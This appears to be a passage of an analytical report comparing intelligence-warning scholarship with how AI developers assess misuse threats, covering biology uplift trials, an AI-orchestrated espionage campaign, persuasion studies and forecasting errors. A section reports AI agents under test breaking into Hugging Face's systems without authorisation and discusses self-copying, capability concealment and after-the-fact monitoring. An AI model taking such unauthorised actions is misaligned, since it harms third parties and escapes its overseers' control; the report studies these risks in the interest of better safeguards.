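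California relies more on disclosure. Its law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear, according to the study, what would count as a violation. The law gives companies some reason to keep their promises about threat assessment, but it may also encourage them to make vague promises that are harder to break.

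New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, imposes no testing duties yet. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The state laws may not last. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating. He says the bill would undo most of the California and New York laws and stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and tests or obtain independent evaluations. Wiblin is campaigning for more outside pressure on AI companies, and the draft could change before anyone introduces it.

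### Pressure without proof of displacement

There are no public figures on how specialists at any one company spent their time at two different dates, which would be needed to show that urgent work is displacing broad assessment.

The known transfers of 2026 do not fit the pattern well. Anthropic moved people from products and model training to security measures that could take months to build. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been hiring specialists in severe risks, whereas the American intelligence agencies were cutting analysts when their long-term work declined. But a growing company can add threat analysts even as their share of its staff falls, so new posts alone don't show that broad threat assessment is keeping up with the number of models and products it has to cover.

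The short testing windows are better evidence of pressure, because they leave enough time to find a jailbreak but not to study capability at length. They affect outside testers most directly, since a developer's own staff can start earlier, although the ten-day delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that staff are also under pressure from the release date. Anthropic's pause in cyber evaluations is the clearest case of urgent work interrupting broad assessment, but the evaluations resumed, and soon afterwards, in September, the company published its tests of targeting and conventional weapons.

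Analysts on OpenAI's strategic team are expected, according to their advertised duties, to both forecast distant risks and produce rapid analysis. The rapid work could crowd out the forecasting, as Robert Hutchings worried would happen at the National Intelligence Council. OpenAI has not disclosed how the analysts divide their time, so it is unclear whether this is happening.

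## Which kind of warning prevents attacks

Losing long-term analysis does harm only if the analysis would have helped to prevent attacks or limit their damage. Davis thinks it would, because strategic warning gets governments to prepare, which limits the damage even from attacks nobody saw coming. Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer who now studies intelligence failures, thinks leaders rarely act on general warnings. In his view, agencies stop attacks when they learn precisely what a particular group is planning and leaders are ready to listen.

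### Davis on preparing for surprise

Davis starts from the claim that no agency can eliminate tactical surprise. Attackers learn from earlier attempts, and a simple deception or a small change of method may hide the next attempt. Even an accurate tactical warning can fail, because officials are busy, remember false alarms, and don't want to pay for a defence that may prove unnecessary.

If some attacks will always come as a surprise, governments need defences that work without specific warning. Davis compares this to protecting a house. The owner can't know when a burglar will come, but lights may put the burglar off, good locks may keep him out, and an alarm may make him grab a few things and run.

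Davis would judge warning analysts by how much damage they help avoid, not by how often their predictions come true. He would also have them choose topics mainly by how much harm a threat could do rather than how likely it is. He cites scholars who argue that a government that is prepared but has no specific warning can limit damage better than one that is warned but unprepared. This is why he wanted more analysts to work on strategic warning.

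The disagreement with Dahl is easier to see in a simple formula:

expected damage = *n* × (1 − *q*) × *L*

Total damage is *n*(1 − *q*)*L*, where *n* is the number of attempted attacks, *q* is the share that specific intelligence stops, and *L* is the average damage from each of the rest. Suppose there are ten attempts, intelligence stops 60% of them, and each of the rest does 100 units of damage, for a total of 400. Better tactical intelligence that stops 70% would reduce the total to 300, while preparation that halves the damage from each attack would reduce it to 200. But if there is only a one-in-four chance that leaders will pay for the preparation, the expected total with that option is 350, and tactical intelligence is the better investment.

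Davis knows that officials may refuse to pay for precautions. Like a homeowner buying locks, they have to spend the money without knowing whether the threat will ever come, and others may laugh at them for it. He would therefore involve these officials at every stage, from choosing which threats to study to deciding which signs of danger to watch for. While analysts are scarce, he would start by asking officials which developments they fear most. He accepts that officials could bend the analysis to suit their policies, as Kent feared in 1949, but he thinks firm leadership can prevent this.

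### Dahl on precise intelligence

After almost every surprise attack, investigators find that agencies had received warnings. In *Interview with Assoc. Prof. Erik J. Dahl* (Journal of Intelligence Research and Studies, 2024), Dahl says these warnings too often described a danger in general terms, and that leaders need something more specific before they will act. Investigators, by contrast, often conclude that analysts lacked the imagination to "connect the dots".

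Even precise intelligence helps only if leaders are ready to believe a warning and act on it, a readiness Dahl calls receptivity. He thinks receptivity comes mostly from familiarity. American commanders have often trained or studied with intelligence officers, so they already know and trust one another when they serve together.

Most inquiries examine only failures, and Dahl thinks this leads them to the wrong remedies. An investigator who finds that agencies cooperated poorly before an attack can't tell whether they cooperated just as poorly before attacks they prevented. Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) therefore compares failures with successes. It pairs Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, and the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa with a plot that authorities stopped in New York in 1993.

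The New York plotters meant to bomb the United Nations headquarters, a federal building and two road tunnels. The FBI had an informant among them and arrested them while they were mixing the explosives. A few months earlier, the same agencies had failed to prevent the first bombing of the World Trade Center. In *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a 2008 Belfer Center policy brief, Dahl uses the contrast to argue that agencies can succeed without reorganising. He attributes the change to the first bombing, which made police look for other extremist groups and made senior officials more willing to listen.

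That explanation also supports Davis's view. The first bombing convinced officials that the danger had grown, which is what strategic warning is supposed to do, and they then found the specific plot. Davis in turn concedes something to Dahl. He counts the American effort to defuse war preparations by India and Pakistan in the early 1990s as a success for strategic warning, but says officials generally act in such cases when analysts have strong evidence and do not have to rely too heavily on inference.

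### The 176 failed plots

Dahl's largest body of evidence is a set of 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. He identified them in *The Plots that Failed* (2011), using press reports, government statements and court records. He counted an attack as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if it neither killed intended victims nor caused significant destruction. He left out attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan.

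In 15 cases the attackers tried and failed. In nine they called the attack off, and in 24 the public record was too thin or contradictory to show what had happened. Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128. Dahl then looked for the factors that had helped stop each of these, separating plots inside the United States from plots abroad. A plot could have more than one factor.

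| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic plots (89) | Overseas plots (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

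Informants and tips helped stop about three-quarters of the domestic plots. One investigation began in January 2006, when a group of men took a video to an electronics shop to be copied to DVD. An employee saw that the video showed them firing what looked like automatic rifles and told the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months, then arrested the men when two of them tried to buy machine guns. They had been planning to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey. Dahl concludes that agencies usually stop plots because someone tells them what the plotters are doing, rather than because an analyst pieces together scattered clues.

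### What a list of foiled plots leaves out

Dahl acknowledges that he selected his cases by their outcome. Without successful attacks for comparison, he can't show that informants were the reason plots failed, since police may also have had informants near plots that succeeded.

Suppose another 20 domestic plots had succeeded. If informants or tips had played a part in 15 of them, the authorities would have stopped 81% of the plots with such intelligence and 82% of those without it, so the intelligence would have made no difference. If informants or tips had played a part in only two, the figures would be 97% and 56%, and the intelligence would look very valuable. Dahl's figure of 66 out of 89 is compatible with either result.

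Secrecy probably distorts the figures too. Informants often appear in court records, while agencies tend to keep interceptions and interrogations classified. Some of the plots might never have become attacks. The "Lackawanna Six", a group of Yemeni-Americans from the Buffalo area, had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, but they were not plotting anything when the FBI arrested them in 2002.

General preparation may deter attacks before there is a plot to count, which is a larger problem for Dahl's case against strategic warning. Imagine that 100 groups consider an attack. Guards and barriers discourage 60 of them, and informants expose 30 of the other 40. A list of foiled plots would include the 30 that informants exposed but none of the 60 attacks that guards and barriers deterred. The effects of preparation might appear in the 15 attempts that failed, many of which were against embassies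 and military sites abroad, but Dahl analyzes in detail only the 128 plots that outsiders stopped.

Including successful attacks would solve only part of this problem. Stanford FSI's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes a project that compares failed, foiled, completed and successful attacks. It covers 121 plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017. Researchers can use such data to check whether informants were less common in the plots that succeeded, but they still can't count the people who never began to plot.

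Dahl's study is therefore good evidence about how the authorities stop plots already under way, but it can't measure what strategic warning achieves, so it only weakly supports moving analysts from strategic to tactical warning.

### Pearl Harbor

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an air attack on Pearl Harbor was a standard scenario in annual U.S. fleet exercises from 1928 on. On 27 November 1941, ten days before the Japanese attack, the Navy warned its commanders that Japan might make an aggressive move in any direction. Naval analysts in Hawaii expected the target to be Malaya.

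Dahl argues that the commanders had plenty of general warning but lacked the precise intelligence they needed, and that they responded poorly to what they had. After the attack, the Navy put more effort into breaking Japanese codes. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* reports that codebreakers in Hawaii learned to read part of Japan's naval traffic and concluded that its next major target was Midway Island. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, trusted their analysis and won the battle. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* presents this comparison as Dahl's most convincing evidence. However, the two cases differ in more than the quality of the intelligence, because by the time of Midway the United States was at war and no commander needed persuading that Japan might attack.

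Someone who favours preparation can argue that the commanders in Hawaii could have acted without knowing Japan's plan. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues that they had ample signs of danger but waited for clearer ones. About an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators reported a group of aircraft approaching the island. The officer on duty assumed they were American bombers and did not check. A standing rule to identify every unknown aircraft would have required no intelligence about Japan. It could not have prevented the attack, but with most of an hour's notice, the defenders might have reduced the damage.

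### September 2001

Davis and Dahl largely agree about what happened before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Intelligence agencies had warned repeatedly that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely. Davis says officials received and believed these warnings. Official and private studies had begun to recommend tougher screening of air passengers, stricter enforcement of immigration law and closer cooperation between agencies, but the government did not take measures that matched the danger.

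Davis relates this to what some observers call "inconvenient warning", in which officials accept that a threat is real but are not convinced enough to pay for action, offend powerful interests or disrupt established habits. He thinks they might have been more committed to the judgement if they had helped to reach it.

Dahl thinks the warnings needed better evidence. In a talk reported by START, a terrorism research centre, he described a warning to the Federal Aviation Administration that terrorists might hijack airliners and use them as bombs. The warning lacked solid evidence, so it did not convince the people who could have acted on it.

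Either remedy might have worked. Officials who had helped develop the warning might have paid for stronger screening, and precise intelligence about the hijackers might have led to arrests. Dahl himself says hindsight can identify missed opportunities but can't show that taking them would have prevented the attacks.

Robert Haddick, in Small Wars Journal's *This Week at War* (2012), called both Pearl Harbor and the September 2001 attacks tactical surprises, because the government already knew about Japan's ambitions and about al-Qaeda. He was responding to a new five-year plan from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which made preventing strategic surprise a central aim. Haddick considered strategic warning vital but did not want the agency to pursue it at the expense of tactical warning. He found no connection between the government's long-range *Global Trends* reports and any change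 in policy. He also thought a visible ability to detect attacks could deter them, and suggested that Japan might have held back in 1941 if American commanders had shown they could detect an attack.

To deal with surprise, Haddick wants governments to keep diplomatic and military resources in reserve, which is close to Davis's advice. A reader commenting on the column disputed Haddick's emphasis on tactical warning. The reader argued that leaders with a mistaken strategic view will dismiss any tactical intelligence that contradicts it, as Stalin did when his own troops saw German forces massing in 1941.

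### October 1973 and October 2023

The two surprise attacks on Israel support that objection. In both cases Israeli intelligence had specific signs of an attack and explained them away.

Before October 1973, Israeli intelligence relied on a set of assumptions known as "the Concept". Analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from hitting targets deep inside Egypt. They therefore watched Egypt's airfields. But Egypt had decided that it would lose too many aircraft in an air campaign, and planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead.

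Copple describes how Egypt had prepared Israel to ignore the signs of an attack. Egypt's army had held a yearly exercise near the canal since the late 1960s, so a build-up of troops there each autumn looked normal. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October it announced the release of 20,000 of them. Israel had planned to call up its reserves at least two days before a war, but it began a partial call-up only on the morning of 6 October, the day Egypt attacked.

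Fifty years later, Israeli intelligence had even more specific information about Hamas. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) cites reports that Israeli intelligence had obtained a copy of the attack plan at least a year in advance. In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training for at least part of the plan, and soldiers who monitored the border saw Hamas rehearsing how to break through the fence. Senior officers judged the plan beyond Hamas's abilities. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence thought Hamas could break through in a few places at most. On 7 October about 4,000 attackers crossed in around 30 places, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages.

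Wirtz explains the mistake with an idea from the intelligence scholar Michael Handel. The riskier an attack looks, the less seriously the defender takes it, which makes it less risky to carry out. The Israeli officers were right that Hamas could not defeat an alert army, but they did not ask what Hamas could do before the army responded. Wirtz wrote only months after the attack and expected the full record to take years to emerge.

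Dahl requires receptive leaders as well as precise intelligence, so neither case refutes him. In the 2024 interview he says a fixed belief about the enemy blinded Israeli leaders in 1973, and the same thing seems to have happened in 2023. But the cases are evidence against a developer or government expecting more tactical intelligence to be enough on its own. Leaders' receptivity depended on the general picture they already had, which strategic analysts help to form.

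Receptivity is also hard to test independently, because a historian can call leaders receptive if they acted on a warning and unreceptive if they ignored it. The idea explains more when there is separate evidence of the relationship between leaders and analysts, such as Nimitz's trust in his codebreakers. The reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly regrets that Dahl's short account of 1973 covers only why the Americans missed the attack, when the Israeli leaders' response could have provided such evidence.

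Davis's methods can partly correct mistaken general beliefs. He wants analysts to identify the assumption a judgement depends on, ask what would follow if it were false, and list the signs that would show it is false. If Israeli analysts had applied these steps to the Concept, they might have asked how Egypt could attack without new aircraft. Preparation could also have helped in 2023, when the Israeli army apparently had no plan for a large surprise attack from Gaza and its border units were at half strength because of a holiday.

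However, institutions don't always retain such lessons. After the 1973 war, an Israeli commission recommended more diverse views and more dissent within intelligence analysis, but Copple observes that the same faults reappeared fifty years later.

Even a precise warning that is believed may not prevent an attack. American and British agencies warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead and correctly predicted when it would begin. The French and German governments were caught off guard because they did not believe Russia's president was serious. The warning did not stop the invasion and could only help governments prepare for it.

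### Four functions of warning

These cases don't divide neatly into strategic and tactical failures. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, proposes that agencies phase out the two terms. Drawing on earlier writing about warning and on consultations with experts, he distinguishes four functions:

- Exploratory warning looks across the whole range of threats and informs strategy, planning and the division of resources.
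- Transition warning follows particular threats closely, so that leaders know when to carry out a plan or take preventive action.
- Dynamic warning helps leaders position forces and resources during a crisis.
- Explicit warning puts the case persuasively to the people who have the authority to act.

Transition warning covers a gap in the older scheme. Haddick says that before September 2001 the government failed to recognise that al-Qaeda had turned from a strategic problem into a tactical one. An agency with good long-range analysts and good investigators could still have nobody responsible for noticing that change. Making explicit warning a separate function also gives someone the job of persuading leaders, which Davis and Dahl both consider essential. Proctor offers a way to organise the work but does not show that agencies that adopt it prevent more attacks.

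### What carries over to AI developers

A developer can run something close to a controlled experiment on the threat from its own model, which an intelligence agency can't do with an adversary. If analysts fear that Tern would help beginners take over a hospital's network, they can test how beginners do with and without it, strengthen the safeguards and repeat the test. Executives can therefore get firmer evidence for a general warning than officials had before September 2001. They can also change the product, while an agency can't change an enemy's weapons.

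Like tactical warning, red-teaming concerns particular failures, but it is a form of preparation rather than warning. Davis compares it to checking the locks. An exploit shows how someone could get past a safeguard, but not who will try, when or against whom. Dahl's policy brief lists red teams that try to think like the enemy among the reforms he considered unlikely to prevent attacks in the short term. His evidence better supports looking for attackers among a developer's users, as Anthropic's threat-intelligence staff do. Neither Dahl nor Davis provides evidence that a developer should prioritize red-teaming over broad assessment.

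Those investigators see much less of an attacker's plans than the FBI saw at Fort Dix. A developer can read requests to its own service, but an attacker can also use another company's model, download an open one or plan without a computer. The developer also has few ways to place an informant in a group or follow its members. Investigators who can read the requests may still not know what the work is for, as in Anthropic's case of the virus researchers.

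The Concept illustrates a risk in how developers use capability thresholds. An agreed threshold can make leaders more receptive to warnings, as OpenAI's response to Astra suggests. But Israeli intelligence had a list of conditions it expected Egypt to meet before going to war, and Egypt attacked without meeting them. Suppose Tern's developer will restrict it only if it can complete an attack on its own. A criminal group that can do the one step that is difficult for Tern could use it to cause the same harm before it reaches the threshold.

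Acting on a warning is expensive for a developer too. A delay reduces revenue and may let a competitor get ahead, and stricter safeguards block some legitimate customers. These losses are immediate, while the harm might never happen. A homeowner who acts on a warning protects his own property, but much of the harm from a misused model would fall on people outside the company.

It is uncertain how well Dahl's findings about receptivity apply to company executives. A second review in Strategic Studies Quarterly points out that military commanders are used to deciding under uncertainty, and that Dahl does not examine how they may differ from other recipients of warnings. Anthropic's delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only weak evidence that executives are receptive, because waiting ten days is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a model.

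## Whether threat assessments foresee what happens

A developer that follows a mistaken threat assessment may spend months building safeguards against the wrong attackers. The argument for putting broad assessment first therefore depends partly on how well past assessments have matched later events.

### How to score a forecast

A fair test of a threat assessment compares what later happened with a threat named in advance, including an actor, a route to harm and a rough date. Without those details, almost any assessment can look accurate. In November 1941, for example, the US Navy warned that Japan might move in any direction, which would have fit an attack anywhere else as well as it fit Pearl Harbor.

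A frontier safety framework can be right or wrong about who would cause harm and how, but rarely about when, because it usually gives no date. The Frontier Model Forum compares its members' cyber thresholds in a report on managing cyber risk, and none has a date. Several also depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so people can disagree about whether a model has crossed them.

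Forecasts are harder to score when the predicted harm doesn't occur. Suppose Tern's analysts predict 20 extra attacks a year, the developer adds safeguards, and investigators then find only one. The analysts may have overestimated the danger, or the safeguards may have stopped the other 19. To tell which, investigators can look for blocked attempts and for similar attacks that used less protected models. Researchers can also test Tern with its safeguards off. If it would give attackers little help even then, the safeguards are probably not the reason there were so few attacks.

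For very rare harms, even a long period in which none occurs is weak evidence. If an engineered pandemic had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 99% chance of going ten years without one.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

One of the main biological forecasts was that AI models would help untrained people do work that used to need an expert. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this forecast in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

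The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so a weak result can't be due to them. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

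The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) had predicted 27% and 12%.

Both predictions were much too high, but the forecasters may have been right about uplift. They expected access to models to make success 2.25 times as likely. The observed ratio was 0.79, but only nine people succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.24 to 2.62) and includes their figure. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

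In a post-hoc analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval runs from a moderate handicap to a large benefit, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. People with models also got further through the procedures. Of the 22 recorded steps, they reached all but one more often than the other group did.

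Participants had trouble getting reliable help. On the DNA task, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Newer models may help novices more, and novices may become better at using them. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

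Actual misuse has involved different people from those in this forecast. Anthropic aimed the biological safeguards on its older models mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. But all five biological cases in its September 2026 report involved working scientists, and most of the projects were linked to a state. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm.

One of the five cases suggests that safeguards reduced the help a researcher received. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu experiments, but only with two of Anthropic's weaker models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. In two other cases, scientists redesigned toxins with little interference. The classifier was meant to keep known weapons from novices, but these scientists were working on new compounds.

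Anthropic may still have been right to worry about novices. They may be missing from the report because classifiers stopped them, because the models were not helpful enough, or because Anthropic chose to publish its most notable cases. But a threat model built around novices gave little guidance on trained scientists, who can do much more with the same answer.

### An automated espionage campaign

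In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to automate 80–90% of the work of breaking in, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and published its findings in November.

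Developers had anticipated the route fairly well in their frameworks. Most of the frameworks the Frontier Model Forum compared include attacks that an AI system carries out with little or no human help, such as Meta's scenario of an automated attack on a corporate network. The comparison is undated, so it doesn't show that every company had set its threshold before the campaign. OpenAI, at least, had published the relevant version of its framework beforehand, in April 2025.

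The frameworks were less accurate about who the attacker would be. According to the Forum, they concentrate on how AI could help people with little skill and generally have no thresholds for skilled, well-resourced groups. Microsoft's is a partial exception, since its Critical level includes help for "a well-resourced and expert actor". The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms, but acknowledges that they could do great harm. Low-skilled attackers were also a real threat. A month before it detected the campaign, Anthropic had reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills was selling AI-generated ransomware.

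Anthropic's tests had shown models' cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and it had expected them to keep improving, but the speed still surprised it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that what stood out was how quickly this had happened at scale.

OpenAI's investigators had seen much less ambitious misuse. In October 2025 the company reported no evidence that attackers were using its models to produce novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who added AI to their existing methods rather than building new methods around it.

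Both companies may have described their own services correctly. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the espionage group with the other attackers in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. The group used 30 known techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic considers medium-risk. It stood out because it had Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. That way of working was new, and investigators at one company could not see that it had already appeared at another.

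By September 2026, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated working this way, from state services to individuals. In most of the cyber cases it described, AI directly carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. The frameworks' concern about automation was therefore justified, and it applied to more kinds of attacker than they had emphasised.

### Persuasion after OpenAI stopped tracking it

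OpenAI's earlier framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, but the company dropped persuasion as a category in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI would no longer specifically evaluate how persuasive its models were, although recent models had already reached its "medium" risk level.

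When it explained the change, OpenAI noted that its rules prohibit using its products to manipulate political views. thezvi quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and objects that the new framework does not list persuasion even as a Research Category, its lower tier. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. OpenAI had not predicted that its models would remain weak persuaders, so the change is better judged as a decision about which risks to watch than as a forecast.

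Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since measured persuasion, the capability that OpenAI stopped testing. Their study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

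AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had voted on which policies to argue for and had been paid to research them. After about eight hours of coaching, including the chance to practise against the same AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In a later experiment, professional canvassers trailed the AI by 5.9 points.

Much of AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones did.

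In the final experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. So AI's advantage held for at least one small decision involving real money.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The researchers also point out that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

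Actual influence operations support the point about reach. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI. In another case, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

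This evidence does not show that persuasive AI has caused the kind of severe harm that frameworks are meant to address. But OpenAI stopped regularly measuring persuasion while the capability was still growing, which left outside researchers to establish how persuasive the models had become.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had warned of related dangers well before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's first framework tracked model autonomy, and the 2025 version added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their capabilities.

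The 2025 version also covered harm from misaligned models used within the company. A commentary published at the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called this a major improvement but said the proposed safeguards against misalignment were inadequate. It also noted that OpenAI generally did not specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards would work.

The closest known warning, about self-copying and sabotage, appeared in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card five months before the break-in. Attacking another company during a test is different, but it depends on much the same combination of skill and unauthorised action, so OpenAI had identified the general danger.

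Its preparations were incomplete, since it monitored internal use only after the fact and not in every run. Anthropic had likewise overlooked evaluations in its security programme. Both companies seem to have treated tests mainly as a way to measure danger and to have paid too little attention to the danger of running them.

thezvi had criticised a related weakness in 2025, arguing that a developer could not rely on a plan to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". The Hugging Face case supports this criticism. Stricter isolation and real-time monitoring would have been useful whatever the agents did, much as Davis's locks work without a forecast of the burglar's arrival.

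The table gives a verdict on each of the four cases. The last column is confidence in the verdict.

| Threat | Forecast | Observation | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices doing dangerous biology with AI | 27% would finish the core tasks with models and 12% without | 5.2% with models and 6.6% without | Success rates too high, uplift unresolved | High on the rates, low on uplift |
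| Automated cyberattack | Frameworks named automated attacks but mostly emphasised low-skilled attackers, with no date | A state-sponsored group automated most of a campaign in 2025 | Right about the route, incomplete about the actor | Moderate |
| Mass persuasion | OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025 | AI beat experts in text conversations, but most of the effect faded | Capability needed watching, severe harm not shown | Moderate |
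| Models acting without authority | OpenAI warned of self-copying and sabotage | Agents under test broke into another company | General danger foreseen, preparations incomplete | Moderate |

### Errors about timing

Experts have tended to underestimate how quickly models will improve on benchmarks. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, whom it surveys regularly, about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had found the same kind of error on three older benchmarks.

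The jump is less dramatic than it sounds, because each extra problem solved adds almost seven percentage points. A reader commenting on the post noted that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved three between them, and none had solved more than one.

A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, run in April and May 2026, shows a similar pattern for METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. By 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, achieving most of the expected gain with more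 than seven months left.

The forecasters in the biology trial made the opposite mistake, expecting novices to do much better than they did. Benchmark scores can rise quickly while people still struggle to turn a model's answers into results, particularly in a laboratory. Analysts therefore need separate forecasts for what a model can do in a test and how much a real attacker would gain from it. An analyst who uses the first forecast in place of the second could expect a capability later than it arrives and still overestimate the harm.

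Developers may forecast better over shorter periods because they can see their own unreleased models. For example, OpenAI's forecast in late 2025 that it would soon reach its High cyber threshold was useful even though the date was vague. Over longer periods, the spread of opinion may be more informative than the median. A quarter of superforecasters expected models to solve at least 60% of the hard programming problems by 2030, almost twice the median expert's figure. Because safeguards take months to build, a developer could plan around the faster forecasts and postpone the most expensive measures until test results confirm those forecasts.

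### Observed misuse and the threats ranked highest

Developers' reports on actual misuse contain many harms that rank low in their frameworks or are missing from them. OpenAI's February 2026 report has seven named case studies. Two cover scams, four cover influence operations, and one covers accounts in China that sought information about Americans and drafted emails to officials and policy analysts. None involves biological weapons or a major cyberattack.

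One of the scams, which OpenAI traced to Cambodia, posed as a dating service for men in Indonesia and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. OpenAI relied mostly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and could not verify their earnings. Of the companies the Frontier Model Forum compared, only Meta has a cyber threshold that explicitly covers large-scale fraud.

Frequency alone is a poor reason to change the ranking of threats. Suppose that scams using a model take $5,000 from each of 10,000 victims a year, or $50 million in total. If the same model created a one-in-1,000 annual chance of a pandemic costing $1 trillion, the expected loss from the pandemic would be $1 billion a year. Investigators would see thousands of scams and most likely no pandemic, yet the pandemic risk would deserve more attention. But the ranking would depend almost entirely on the one-in-1,000 estimate, which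 misuse reports can't confirm.

The reports also reflect what investigators look for and what companies choose to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Only two of the seven areas they cover, cyberattack and biological misuse, are among the severe risks that industry frameworks agree on. The others are influence operations, surveillance, scams, conventional weapons and distillation.

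Anthropic's study of banned accounts is more systematic, but it covers only cyber misuse and only accounts with enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues scored how worrying each of the 832 attackers was, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible impact. The share they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

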